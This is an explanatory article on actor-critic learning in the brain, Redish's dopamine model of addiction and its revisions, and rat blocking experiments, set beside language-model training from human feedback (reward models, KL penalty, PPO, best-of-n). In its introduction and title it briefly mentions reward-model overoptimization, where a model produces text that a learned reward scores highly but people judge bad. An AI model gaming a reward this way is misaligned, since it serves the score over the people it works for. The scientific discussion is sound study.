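# Drug-corrupted dopamine critics and reward-model overoptimization in language models

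## Actors, critics and rewards in the striatum and in language-model training

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a system can improve its behaviour from rewards, without being shown the right action. Its first ideas came from experiments on animal learning. Neuroscientists have since used its algorithms to model the striatum, a group of cell clusters deep in the brain that helps to select actions. Engineers use the same family of algorithms to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to produce text that people prefer.

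Both settings have a known failure in which an evaluation is too high. In the neuroscientist David Redish's 2004 model of addiction, a drug adds a term to the brain's learning signal that learning cannot cancel, so the values attached to drug-taking climb. A language model in training can produce text that a learned measure of quality scores highly but that people would call bad. The two failures look alike, but how alike they are depends on what the parts of each system do.

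### Delayed reward and the prediction error

A chess player who loses on move forty knows that something went wrong, but the mistake may have come on move twelve. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, describes this as the temporal credit assignment problem, in which feedback generally reflects everything the learner has done so far and the learner has to work out which actions deserve credit or blame. A rat that must press a lever before it can walk to a spout and drink has the same problem, because only the drink is rewarding, even though the lever press made it possible.

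The actor-critic architecture splits the learner into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. Changes in the critic's predictions serve as immediate feedback for the actor. Takahashi, Schoenbaum and Niv (2008), in *Silencing the Critics*, compare the critic to a coach who can tell a player whether a move helped without waiting for the game to end. The coach's advice is useful only if it concerns winning, so praise for capturing a pawn does harm if the capture gave up a better position.

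The critic learns the value of a state, V(s), which is the total future reward expected from state s. A state is the learner's current situation as far as its senses reveal it. Barto weights near rewards more heavily than distant ones with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so the value is the next reward, plus γ times the one after, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step counts for 0.81. The formulas below leave γ out, as Takahashi and colleagues do. A state's value also depends on how the actor behaves, since the same position in a game is worth more to a player who will play it well.

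Correct values obey a simple rule. Everything the learner expects from the old state must equal the reward it collects on leaving that state plus everything it expects from the new one:

V(old) = r + V(new)

Barto adds the less obvious converse, that predictions which satisfy the rule at every step must be correct. Any mismatch is therefore an error, and the mismatch is the prediction error δ:

δ = r + V(new) − V(old)

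A positive δ means that things have turned out better than the critic predicted, and a negative δ means worse. This one number drives two updates:

critic: V(old) ← V(old) + ηδ

actor: π(a | old) ← π(a | old) + ηδ

Here η is a learning rate between 0 and 1 (the two parts may use different rates), and π(a | old) is the propensity to take action a in the old state. The actor's update applies only to the action the learner took. Learning from the gap between successive predictions is called temporal-difference learning.

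The critic corrects one guess by moving it towards another. Barto justifies this by pointing out that the new guess contains real information, the reward r that has just arrived. He calls this "the blind being led by the slightly less blind", and notes that under fairly general conditions the predictions converge to the correct ones.

Suppose that on every trial a rat sees a light, presses a lever, hears a click, walks to a spout and drinks. The drink gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. All values start at zero, and η is 0.5. Because the light comes on at unpredictable times, the waiting period before it keeps a value of zero.

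| Trial | δ at the light | δ at the click | δ at the drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On trial 1 the drink is unexpected, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. The critic raises the value of the click to 0.5, and the actor strengthens the action just before the drink, walking to the spout. The lever press gets no credit yet. On trial 2 the click already has a value, so δ at the click is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. That error strengthens the lever press, though no reward has arrived, and raises the value of the light to 0.25. At the drink, δ falls to 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Over further trials the error moves back to the light, leaving none at the drink. Each row adds up to 1, the size of the reward, because every value is added once and subtracted once.

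In Barto's own worked example, every prediction error ends at zero, including the error at the first stimulus. Animals' prediction errors are more like those in the table. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) describes conditioning experiments in which the cue still produces a positive error after training, while the reward produces none. If nothing predicts the cue, its arrival is better than expected every time.

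### A proposed map of the parts in the brain

Dopamine is the candidate for δ. The neurons that release it lie in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta, and send fibres to the striatum. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from such neurons in monkeys and found that they fired in a burst when an unexpected reward arrived. As the animals learned, the burst moved back to the cue. When an expected reward failed to come, firing dropped below its resting rate at the time the reward was due. This matches the formula, which gives δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for a missing drink after long training in the example above. Keiflin and Janak report that researchers have since seen the shift from reward to cue in rats and mice too.

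Keiflin and Janak describe an experiment by Steinberg and colleagues that directly tested whether the bursts cause learning, which a resemblance in timing cannot show. Rats learned that a sound predicted sugar, and the experimenters then added a visual cue to the sound. Rats normally learn little about such an added cue, because the sound already predicts the sugar and leaves no error to learn from. But the rats did learn about the visual cue when the experimenters used light to activate genetically modified dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived. The same stimulation between trials had no such effect. This is good evidence that dopamine can act as a teaching signal, though researchers still dispute whether δ is the right description of it.

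Takahashi and colleagues set out a map for the rest of the architecture:

- The critic's values lie in the connections from the cortex to the ventral striatum, the lower part of the structure, which includes the nucleus accumbens.
- The actor's propensities lie in the connections from the cortex to the dorsolateral striatum, the upper and outer part, which other experiments link to habits.
- The dopamine neurons of the midbrain compute δ and send it to both.
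- Information about the reward itself reaches the dopamine neurons from other places, among them the pedunculopontine nucleus in the brainstem and the habenula.

The ventral striatum sends fibres to the dopamine neurons that serve it and to those that serve the dorsal striatum. Its values could therefore enter the error signal that trains both parts, which suits the actor-critic scheme. Dopamine also changes the strength of a connection between a cortical cell and a striatal cell when both have just been active, which is roughly what the actor's update requires.

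The source of reward is best treated as a separate part. Barto puts it in a "fixed critic", which assigns a number to sensory input by rules that evolution has set and experience does not change. The physiology gives this some support. Keiflin and Janak point to the pedunculopontine nucleus and the lateral hypothalamus as inputs to the dopamine neurons, and note that most of the response to reward in these regions does not depend on whether the animal expected it. This fits the reward r rather than the prediction error δ, which should depend on expectation.

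*Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning* (O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues, 2004) tested the division between actor and critic in people. Volunteers in a brain scanner chose between two images, one of which brought fruit juice 60% of the time and the other 30%. In a matching task, the computer chose and the volunteers only indicated which image it had picked. Both tasks require predictions of juice, but only the first requires an actor. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the calculated δ in both tasks. Activity in the anterior caudate, part of the dorsal striatum, followed δ when the volunteers chose, but showed no significant relation to it when the computer chose.

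The result is consistent with a ventral critic and a dorsal actor, but it does not confirm the full mapping. The caudate corresponds to the rat's dorsomedial striatum, which Takahashi and colleagues associate with deliberate, goal-directed choice and leave out of their actor. The scanner also measured activity that tracked δ, which the architecture sends to both actor and critic, so the result is better evidence of where an error signal arrives than of where the brain stores its values.

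Recordings from single neurons give more direct evidence about the values. In an experiment that Takahashi and colleagues discuss, rats learned that one odour meant sugar and another meant bitter quinine. In the control animals, neurons in the ventral striatum began to distinguish the odours before the rats responded accurately, while neurons in the dorsolateral striatum did so later, as the responses became accurate. A critic that learns first and then trains an actor would produce this order. However, the ventral neurons fired more to the quinine odour, for which a pure value signal should be lowest, so they may reflect how much an outcome matters as well as how good it is.

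Researchers interpret the ventral striatum's role differently. A strict critic affects behaviour only through learning, but van der Meer and Redish (2011), in *Ventral striatum*, recall early evidence that the region modulates ongoing behaviour, including an animal's willingness to work for a reward. *Separate neural substrates for skill learning and performance* (2007) reports that in rats the ventral striatum was critical for learning, while the dorsal striatum mattered for performance but not learning. It proposes an actor and a "director" in place of the standard actor-critic architecture, in which the actor also learns.

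An older proposal separated the critic and the actor on a much smaller scale. The striatum contains scattered islands of cells, called patches or striosomes, surrounded by a matrix. In 1995 Houk, Adams and Barto proposed that the patches belong to the critic and the matrix to the actor. Joel, Niv and Ruppin (2002), in *Actor–critic models of the basal ganglia*, explain how that circuit would compute δ. The lateral hypothalamus excites the dopamine neurons when a reward arrives, which supplies r. The patches excite the same neurons quickly by an indirect route through the subthalamic nucleus, which supplies V(new), and inhibit them by a direct and longer-lasting route, which supplies −V(old). When an expected reward arrives, the lasting inhibition cancels the excitation and the dopamine neurons do not respond.

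Joel and colleagues argue that the anatomy contradicts this circuit. The evidence for two-way connections between patches and dopamine neurons came from rats and covered a relatively small group of those neurons. In primates, nobody had shown that the striatal neurons with such connections lay in patches. The route through the subthalamic nucleus seemed to begin in the matrix rather than the patches. The timing was also wrong. Direct inhibition should arrive before excitation that has to cross at least two inhibitory synapses, so the dopamine neurons would receive V(old) − V(new), and a cue for reward would silence them.

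The timing objection also applies to the ventral striatum, whose routes to the dopamine neurons have a similar layout. Joel and colleagues therefore said only that the ventral striatum may be part of the mechanism, and suggested that the prefrontal cortex might provide the fast excitation. Six years later Takahashi and colleagues called the ventral mapping rather well substantiated; Niv was an author of both articles. The patch mapping is also still in use, and *Causal Evidence for Induction of Pessimistic Decision-Making in Primates* treats striosomes as the critic. A ventral critic is best taken as a working hypothesis that has fair support from behaviour and recordings but weaker support from the anatomical connections.

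### Training a language model from human feedback

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats until the response y is complete. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy π and its actions are tokens. Training from human feedback starts with a policy π₀ that has already learned to imitate large amounts of text and, usually, a smaller set of good answers.

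No formula measures the quality of an answer, so developers collect preference comparisons. A person or another model reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Most people find this easier than scoring responses out of ten consistently from day to day.

The comparisons train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a whole response and outputs a single number, r(x, y). The usual method turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

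P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))

Scores of 2 and 1 imply a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response, and scores of 4 and 1 imply 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the difference between two scores affects the probability, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing, and a score of zero has no special meaning. The trained network will give a score to any text, including text unlike anything the labellers compared.

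The policy now trains on these scores. It generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the policy's weights so that higher-scoring responses become more likely. Developers usually keep the reward model fixed during this stage and subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The quantity that the policy learns to maximize is the average, over its own responses, of

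r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The logarithm compares how likely the response is under the trained policy with how likely it was at the start. Its average over responses drawn from the trained policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of π from π₀. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy puts more probability on responses that used to be rare. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers and the starting policy gives each a 50% chance. A trained policy that gives them 90% and 10% has a KL divergence of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The penalty is β times this divergence. At β = 0.1 it subtracts about 0.037 points of reward, so the change gives a net gain if the average score rises by more than that.

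The score arrives only when the response is complete, perhaps hundreds of tokens after the choice that made it good or bad, so the credit assignment problem arises again. Some training algorithms handle it with a value model, another network that predicts the eventual score from a partial response. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers alongside actor-critic learning. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. The reward at each token is zero apart from that token's share of the KL penalty, except at the last token, where the reward model's score is added. If adding a token raises the predicted score from 0.4 to 0.7, and the penalty is negligible, then δ = 0 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

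PPO usually combines the δ at one token with those at later tokens to estimate the token's advantage, which is how much better or worse the choice turned out than the value model predicted. It then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Training also moves the value model's predictions towards the outcomes.

The value model is optional. An alternative is to generate several responses to the same prompt and use their average score as the baseline. In a group that averages 2, a response that scores 3 has an advantage of 1 (before any rescaling), and every token in it gets the same credit, whether it was decisive or filler.

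A reward model can also be used without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each of them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The returned responses still follow a different distribution from the policy's own, and the KL divergence between the two is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n can therefore be compared with a trained policy by how much each gains for a given KL divergence.

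### Two meanings of "critic"

Takahashi and colleagues use "critic" for the part that learns the values of states and computes δ from them, with the reward coming from outside it. Barto uses the word more broadly, for whatever process gives the actor evaluative feedback. In his diagram, the critic contains both an adaptive part that learns values and a fixed part that assigns the primary reward. More loosely, a critic is anything that judges what the actor does.

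In language-model training, one network (the value model) predicts the reward and another (the reward model) supplies it, though some methods have no value model. In a theory of the striatum, the difference between predicting and supplying reward can look like a matter of where to draw the critic's boundary. A comparison of an addicted striatum with an overoptimized language model could match the drug-altered critic to either the value model or the reward model, and the result depends on which meaning of "critic" it uses.

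## How a drug can drive the critic's values up

In ordinary temporal-difference learning, a reward stops changing the critic once the critic predicts it correctly. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, asked what would happen if a drug kept that learning from stopping. Cocaine raises dopamine in the striatum by blocking its removal from the gaps between cells, even when the animal fully expects the dose. If dopamine carries the prediction error δ, every dose produces a positive error, so the critic keeps learning from the drug.

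Redish built the model around cocaine but expected it to apply also to nicotine and heroin, which raise dopamine indirectly. He did not claim that the surge in dopamine is the only effect of these drugs, or the only reason people become addicted to them.

### The altered prediction error

Redish replaces the usual prediction error with

δ = max{γ^d[R + V(new)] − V(old) + D, D}

R, V(new) and V(old) have their usual meanings. The factor γ^d applies the discount factor γ over the delay d, the time spent in the old state. D is the size of the dopamine surge the drug causes on entry to the new state, and max selects the larger of the two quantities in braces.

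In this model, a drug acts as both a reward, R, and an error, D. R makes the drug attractive to a new user, and the critic can learn to predict it. Redish calls D noncompensable because no change in the values can cancel it. Over many doses, D turns casual use into compulsive use. In his simulations of choice, R was 1 and D was only 0.025.

D appears twice in the formula and does two different jobs. The D that follows V(old) is a surge, which adds to whatever error the learner would have had anyway. The D after the comma is a floor, which sets the lowest value that δ can take. If x stands for the ordinary error, γ^d[R + V(new)] − V(old), the formula simplifies to

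δ = max{x + D, D} = D + max{x, 0}

This formula keeps δ from falling below D at the drug. When the drug turns out better than the critic predicted, x is positive and the formula adds all of it to D. When the drug turns out worse, x is negative and the formula replaces it with zero, which leaves δ equal to D.

### The floor causes the divergence

Suppose a rat is at a lever. Pressing it is the only way to leave this state, and every press delivers cocaine and ends the trial. R is 1, D is 0.025, the learning rate is 0.1, there is no discounting, and V starts at zero. On the first visit δ is 1 − 0 + 0.025 = 1.025, and V rises to 0.1025. On later visits δ shrinks as V grows, much as it would for food.

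After about 36 visits, V passes 1. The ordinary error x then becomes negative, because the critic predicts more than the reward of 1 that arrives. With food, this would bring V back down, but here the floor holds δ at 0.025, so V rises by 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 on that visit and every later one.

Removing the "max" but keeping the surge gives δ = 1.025 − V. δ reaches zero when V is 1.025, and V stays there. The table compares the two cases with an ordinary food reward of 1.

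| Visits | V for food | V with surge, no floor | V with surge and floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 36 | 0.977 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.162 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 3.41 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 25.9 |

**The floor alone causes the divergence.** Without a floor, adding the surge D to the error has exactly the same effect as raising R from 1 to 1.025, and the critic learns to predict the larger amount. With a floor but no surge, δ = max{1 − V, 0.025}, and V reaches 0.977 after 36 visits, then climbs by the same 0.0025 a visit, to 3.39 after 1,000.

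In *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) also point out that, without the maximization in Redish's model, the drug's value becomes stable after a few learning steps. The role of the maximization is easy to miss because Redish's verbal argument is mostly about the surge. He reasons that no prediction can cancel the drug's dopamine because the drug produces it whatever the critic predicts. This argument also needs the assumption that a negative error cannot offset the drug. Otherwise, a high enough value would make the rest of δ negative enough to cancel the drug's constant addition.

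The evidence for that assumption is weaker than the evidence for a surge. Dezfouli and colleagues argue that D cannot be cancelled, citing brief dopamine releases that follow the concentration of cocaine in the brain and are unrelated to the animal's responses or to cues. These releases are good evidence that the surge does not depend on expectation, but they do not show that a drop in the neurons' firing would fail to offset it. When discussing what happens when rewards stop, Redish mentions that dopamine neurons reduce their firing much less for a missing reward than they increase it for an unexpected one. That makes a weak negative signal plausible, but the floor requires that there be no negative signal at all.

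Redish wrote that the formula reduces to ordinary learning when D is zero, but it actually becomes max{x, 0}, which still rules out negative errors. *Reward prediction-errors weighted by cue salience produces addictive behaviors in simulations* (Kalhan, Garrido and colleagues, 2023), which Redish co-wrote, points this out and applies the floor only in states where a drug arrives. The correction matters whenever rewards vary. If food is worth 0 on half of all trials and 2 on the other half, its value should settle around 1, but if the error could never be negative, V could never fall and would climb to 2. The rest of this section uses the corrected version.

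The increase in value spreads to earlier states, where the drug has no direct effect. Suppose a light always comes on before the rat reaches the lever. No drug arrives at that step, so the ordinary formula moves the light's value towards the lever's. The lever's value keeps rising by 0.0025 a trial, and the light's value eventually rises at the same rate, about 0.025 behind. A critic could therefore compute its errors correctly in every state but one and still have values that grow without limit in all the states that lead to it.

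### What the model predicts

Redish's simulated agent chose between two paths, one leading to the drug and the other to an ordinary reward whose size he varied. The probability of choosing each path was proportional to the value of the state it led to. If the alternative is worth 2, the values in the table imply that the agent chooses the drug path about 33% of the time after 36 visits, 63% after 1,000 and 93% after 10,000. A larger alternative lowers these percentages. Redish stresses that a large enough alternative can still compete with the drug at any given moment, even though the drug path's value grows without bound. He suggested that this might explain why treatment with vouchers works, but only partly.

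The model also predicts that users become less sensitive to cost with experience. A cost of 0.5 is half the drug's value after 36 visits but only 15% of it after 1,000, so the same price should deter an experienced user less. Economists call demand inelastic when it falls only a little as price rises. In Redish's simulations, the number of choices fell with cost for both kinds of reward, with a slope of −1.5 for natural rewards and −0.8 for the drug. He contrasts this with rational addiction, a theory by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy in which users maximize their own satisfaction over time. On his reading, that theory implies that demand for drugs is about as elastic as demand for anything else.

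Another prediction is that blocking should fail when the reward is a drug. Blocking is the usual failure of animals to learn about a cue added to one that already predicts the reward. With a drug, δ stays at D or above, so the added cue should gain value. Later experiments gave mixed results on this prediction. The expected effect could be small. At the settings of the worked example, a light added to a fully trained tone would take 40 trials to gain 0.1 of value, while a fresh cue would gain that much in one trial.

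Finally, trained animals should show two dopamine signals, because the cue comes to trigger one, as it does with food, and the drug still triggers another. Redish cites a 2003 experiment by Phillips and colleagues in which rats had learned that a sound and light meant cocaine. Both the cue and the cocaine raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens.

All of these predictions depend on the floor. With a surge alone, V settles at 1.025 and δ at the drug falls to zero, so no lasting signal remains to drive learning about a new cue. Once the values had settled, choices would stop shifting towards the drug and the response to cost would stop changing. Evidence for any of the predictions is therefore evidence that something prevents the critic's predictions from cancelling the drug's dopamine signal, which is a stronger claim than that drugs release dopamine.

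### Finite values and lasting preferences

Redish found it "highly unlikely" that values in a real brain grow without bound. He expected biological compensation to limit the effect of cocaine. As one example, he multiplied every R and D by an effectiveness factor of 0.99^n, where n is the number of drug receipts so far. The factor falls to a half after 69 receipts. With this factor, all values stayed finite, and the simulations otherwise behaved much as before.

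In the worked example, the factor is about 0.05 after 300 receipts. The value of the drug state has levelled off near 1 because the increments have become tiny and the floor prevents any fall. But a food reward of 1 now counts for only 0.05, and the critic will lower food's value to match if the animal keeps eating it. The drug's value has stopped growing, but it is about 20 times that of food, and an agent that chooses in proportion to value responds to the ratio. In a later chapter, *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) says that the drug either drives its own value to infinity or, if the brain normalizes its values, drives all other values to zero.

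Dezfouli and colleagues object that the declining factor keeps the numbers finite but has no clear purpose in decision-making. A normal brain would need some reason to have such a mechanism, and they try to supply one with their own model.

### Adding a separate actor

Redish's agent, which has no actor in the strict sense, chooses by comparing the values of the states it could enter, so an inflated value changes its behaviour directly. An actor-critic learner stores its propensities to act separately, and these propensities change only through the critic's δ.

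The same error then raises both the critic's value and the actor's propensity to press the lever. In the worked example, each press adds at least 0.0025 to that propensity if the actor's learning rate is also 0.1. Even if the connections holding V could not represent more than 2, the floor would still keep δ at 0.025 or above whenever the drug arrived, so the actor's propensity would keep rising after V had stopped.

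A separate actor can also learn to avoid the alternative to the drug. Suppose a left turn at a junction leads the rat to the cocaine lever, now valued at 3.41, and a right turn leads to food worth 2. If the rat turns left nine times in ten, the critic values the junction at about 3.27. A right turn then gives δ = 2 − 3.27 = −1.27, and the actor weakens the tendency to turn right. In Redish's agent, the food keeps its value of 2 and is still chosen 37% of the time. In the actor-critic, the junction's inflated value makes δ negative each time the rat chooses food, although food is worth twice the drug's real reward of 1.

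Peter Dayan's version of the actor-critic includes the surge but not the floor. In *Dopamine, Reinforcement Learning, and Addiction*, Dayan (2009) equates a term in his model with the first D in Redish's equation, which is the surge. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2012) explain in *Understanding Addiction as a Pathological State of Multiple Decision Making Processes* that the critic's value in Dayan's model settles at the ordinary value plus D rather than diverging. The actor learns each action's advantage over the learner's usual behaviour in that state. The best action's advantage normally shrinks to zero as that action becomes the usual one, but the drug also acts on the actor's error signal, so the advantage of taking the drug settles at D. The actor can therefore have a lasting bias without a floor or runaway values, although the bias would be slight with D at 0.025.

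Piray and colleagues (2010) model addiction without any surge from the drug. They start from evidence that animals and people with fewer available dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens are more prone to addiction. In their model, a shortage of receptors slows the critic's learning from rewards but not the actor's, so the actor develops an excessive preference for the drug. In an example from Keramati and colleagues, the critic learns at a quarter of the normal rate and the drug reward is 10. The critic eventually reaches the correct value of 10, but its errors add up to four times the usual total, so the actor's preference reaches 40.

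A shock now replaces the drug. In this model, learning from punishment runs at full speed in both parts, so the actor's preference falls by only as much as the critic's value does. If the shock is worth −15, the critic's value falls by 25, from 10 to −15, and the critic then stops producing errors. The actor's preference falls from 40 to 15, still above the zero preference for doing nothing, so the learner keeps pressing the lever even though its critic predicts the shock correctly. In Redish's agent, by contrast, compulsive behaviour comes with inaccurate critic values. Since the model has no D, it can also cover gambling and overeating, and it explains why only some individuals become compulsive.

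### A reward threshold that rises with drug use

Dezfouli and colleagues kept Redish's formula, including the floor, and changed what surrounds it. Their learner uses average-reward learning, which measures every reward against the amount that the learner has recently received per step. The ordinary error becomes

δ = r + V(new) − Q(old, a) − R̄

where Q(old, a) is the value of taking action a in the old state, and R̄ is the running average. An outcome has to beat the average before it strengthens the action that produced it. Subtracting R̄ at every step also puts a price on time, so this form of learning needs no discount factor. The proposal links R̄ to the tonic level of dopamine, the steady background on which the brief bursts occur.

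For cocaine, the error is

δ = max{r + V(new) − Q(old, a) + D, D} − ρ

with ρ = R̄ + κ. The threshold ρ lies outside the braces, so the lowest possible δ is now D − ρ. The surge counts towards the average, so repeated use raises R̄. Once ρ has risen as far as D, δ can reach zero and the drug's value stops growing. The value itself still cannot cancel D, but the threshold can.

The extra term κ represents lasting damage to the reward system. It is zero in a learner that has never had the drug, moves slowly towards a maximum with each dose, and declines slowly with natural rewards. In the simulations the maximum was 2 and each dose closed 0.03% of the remaining gap, so κ reached about 0.9 after 2,000 doses. R̄ adjusts much faster, with each reward counting for 0.5% of the new average. R̄ alone would stop the divergence. κ was added to explain why long-term users respond less to ordinary rewards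 such as money, an effect that Redish's model leaves out. The drug raises the threshold that every reward, including food, has to exceed.

This also reduces patience. Dezfouli and colleagues offered simulated learners a reward of 1 after one step or 15 after seven steps. The more prior drug exposure a learner had, the less often it waited for the larger reward, because a higher threshold subtracts more value for each step of waiting. The preference returned to normal after enough natural rewards.

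Another simulation tested resistance to punishment. The learner could press a lever, which brought a severe shock (−200) and then a reward, or freeze, which brought a penalty of only 2. The shock suppressed pressing for a natural reward however long the training lasted, but it stopped suppressing pressing for cocaine after prolonged use. This result depends on a large D, which the simulations set at 15, compared with 2 for cocaine's ordinary reward and 5 for a natural one. In Redish's model even a tiny D eventually outweighs any penalty, whereas in this model a small D and a small reward never produce compulsion.

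The revised model also predicts blocking. Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a simulated learner with cocaine, then added a tone, and then added a light. In a final test, the learner showed no tendency to choose a lever that turned on the light. By the time the light appeared, the threshold had risen enough to cancel the surge, so there was no error left to give the light value. Blocking should therefore depend on an animal's prior exposure to the drug. After little exposure, the threshold would still be low and δ positive, so the new cue should gain some value.

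Keeping the floor inside the formula makes the learner ignore whatever comes after the drug, as Dezfouli and colleagues point out. If cocaine arrives first and a shock follows, V(new) is very negative, but the "max" discards it and the lever gains value from the first few doses, no matter how severe the shock. If the shock comes before the cocaine, the learner registers it normally and avoids the lever until the drug's value has grown large. Dezfouli and colleagues doubt the prediction for a shock after the drug, and suggest that a softer averaging rule might have to replace the "max", or that punishment might change the values through a route other than dopamine. Redish's original equation has the same problem, so an experiment that reversed the order of drug and shock would test the floor quite directly.

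### Salience and planning

In some later models, the drug no longer acts through the error signal. Kalhan and colleagues describe a 2009 proposal by Zhang and colleagues, in which dopamine controls salience, the power of a cue to make an animal want something. Salience multiplies the reward, so a reward of 5 with a salience of 2 has the same effect as a reward of 10. Salience can change within moments, for example when a user sees a drug cue, whereas the values in Redish's model change only through gradual relearning. Kalhan and colleagues argue that salience multiplies harms too, so a highly salient cue followed by an unexpected harm should put the user off more than usual, which is the opposite of compulsion.

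Their own model applies salience to learning by multiplying each prediction error δ by a weight that depends on the error and on the average of past errors in that state. One part of the weight grows with the square of the sum of these two. If past errors have averaged 1, a new error of 1 gives a sum of 2 and a heavy weight, while a new error of −1 makes this part zero. A state with a history of good surprises therefore learns quickly from further good surprises and slowly from bad ones. The drug can create that history through D, but so could a big gambling win. Since salience only multiplies δ, it has no effect when δ is zero and cannot keep a value rising without a continuing source of positive errors.

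A different objection is that people with addictions don't only repeat old habits, but also find new ways to get money and new places to buy drugs. *Dual-System Learning Models and Drugs of Abuse* (Simon and Daw, 2012) points out that Redish's mechanism cannot explain this, because it changes only stored values, which build up through repetition. To find a new route to the drug, a person has to work out the value of a plan when the need arises, using a model of what each action leads to and how rewarding each outcome is. Standard theories hold that this planning system learns without dopamine's prediction error, δ, so a drug that corrupts δ should not affect planning.

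Simon and Daw consider whether the drug could inflate the planner's record of how rewarding the drug is. Every plan that ended in the drug would then look attractive, including plans the person had never tried. But learning that record requires an error signal for immediate reward, and dopamine neurons also respond to cues when no immediate reward is due. They also suggest that the two systems share values. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead has to estimate the value of everything beyond that point, and it might use the critic's stored values to do so. If the critic had overvalued the dealer's street corner, the person could then plan a new route to it.

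## What animal experiments show about the drug-altered critic

Redish's model and ordinary reinforcement learning make the same predictions about a rat's first few doses of cocaine. Their predictions differ once the rat fully expects the drug, because an ordinary critic then stops learning while Redish's continues. Psychologists already had a procedure for detecting learning at that stage.

### Blocking with cocaine and nicotine

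To test for blocking, experimenters add a light to a tone that already predicts a reward, and later present the light alone. The animals learn little about the light, whereas animals that meet the tone and the light together from the start learn about it readily. Waelti (2001) used this procedure with monkeys and found that dopamine neurons also acquired little response to a blocked cue.

Redish's model predicts that blocking should fail when the reward is a drug. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007) tested this in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, using rats that poked their noses into a hole for injections of cocaine. For five sessions, one group heard a tone with each injection, while the other group had no cue. Both groups then had five sessions in which a tone and a light accompanied every injection. In the final test, the rats could turn on the light by pressing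 a lever, which they had not done before. The light worked as a reward only for the rats without earlier tone training, so cocaine had produced ordinary blocking, contrary to the model's prediction.

How strongly this counts against the model depends on the size of D. In the previous section's worked example, D was 0.025 and the learning rate was 0.1. If a rat already knows the tone, the light's value rises by 0.0025 with each injection and reaches 0.25 after 100. If the rat meets the tone and the light together, the two cues share the credit for the drug's ordinary reward, and the light's value reaches about 0.71 after the same number of injections. Redish's choice of D therefore predicts partial blocking, which a lever-pressing test might not distinguish from complete blocking. With D at 0.5, the blocked light's value would reach 5, which would be easy to detect.

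The result is strong evidence against a large D. It is weaker evidence against unbounded growth, because even a tiny D produces unbounded growth if the animal takes enough doses. In the revision by Dezfouli and colleagues, a rising threshold eventually cancels the surge, so the model predicts blocking in animals with enough exposure to the drug.

Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, argued that cocaine was a poor choice of drug for the test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine, but it also inhibits the firing of dopamine neurons, and brief bursts of that firing are thought to carry the prediction error. Nicotine strengthens these brief signals. They implanted catheters in 134 male rats and gave them either food pellets or infusions of nicotine. For ten daily sessions, some rats received the reward together with a light or tone, while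 comparison rats received the same cue and the reward at separate times. A second cue then accompanied the reward for four sessions. In the test, one lever turned on the second cue and another did nothing. A rat with no interest in the cue should press the two levers about equally often.

With food, the rats made 69% of their presses on the cue lever if they had no useful earlier training and 59% if they had, which is blocking. With nicotine, the figures were 55% and 57%, which did not differ significantly. Nicotine may have abolished blocking, but the rats may instead have failed to learn about the second cue in either condition, since neither nicotine figure was reliably above 50%. In that case, there was no learning to block. A direct comparison of food and nicotine was also not significant (p = 0.08).

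Jaffe and colleagues then analysed the seven rats in the pretrained nicotine group that had responded most to the first cue. These rats made 91% of their presses on the cue lever for the first cue and 74% for the second, which was not a significant drop. In the eight corresponding food rats, the share fell significantly, from 92% to 66%. Jaffe and colleagues took this as a sign that blocking fails in the animals most sensitive to nicotine. But seven rats are too few to show that a drop is absent, and because the same lever was active in both tests, a rat that favoured one side would have scored high for both cues. The nicotine experiment does not settle Redish's prediction, and a clearer version would need enough pairings for the unblocked rats to learn.

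### A dose smaller than expected

Blocking tests whether learning continues when the drug is just as good as the critic predicted. Giving a drug that is worse than predicted tests the floor more directly, because the floor replaces the negative prediction error with a small positive one.

Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, trained rats to press two levers that each delivered a large dose of cocaine, then substantially reduced the dose from one. When the rats could choose between the levers again, their preference for the lower-dose lever had fallen. The researchers concluded that the rats had learned to expect less cocaine from that lever, as they would under ordinary error correction.

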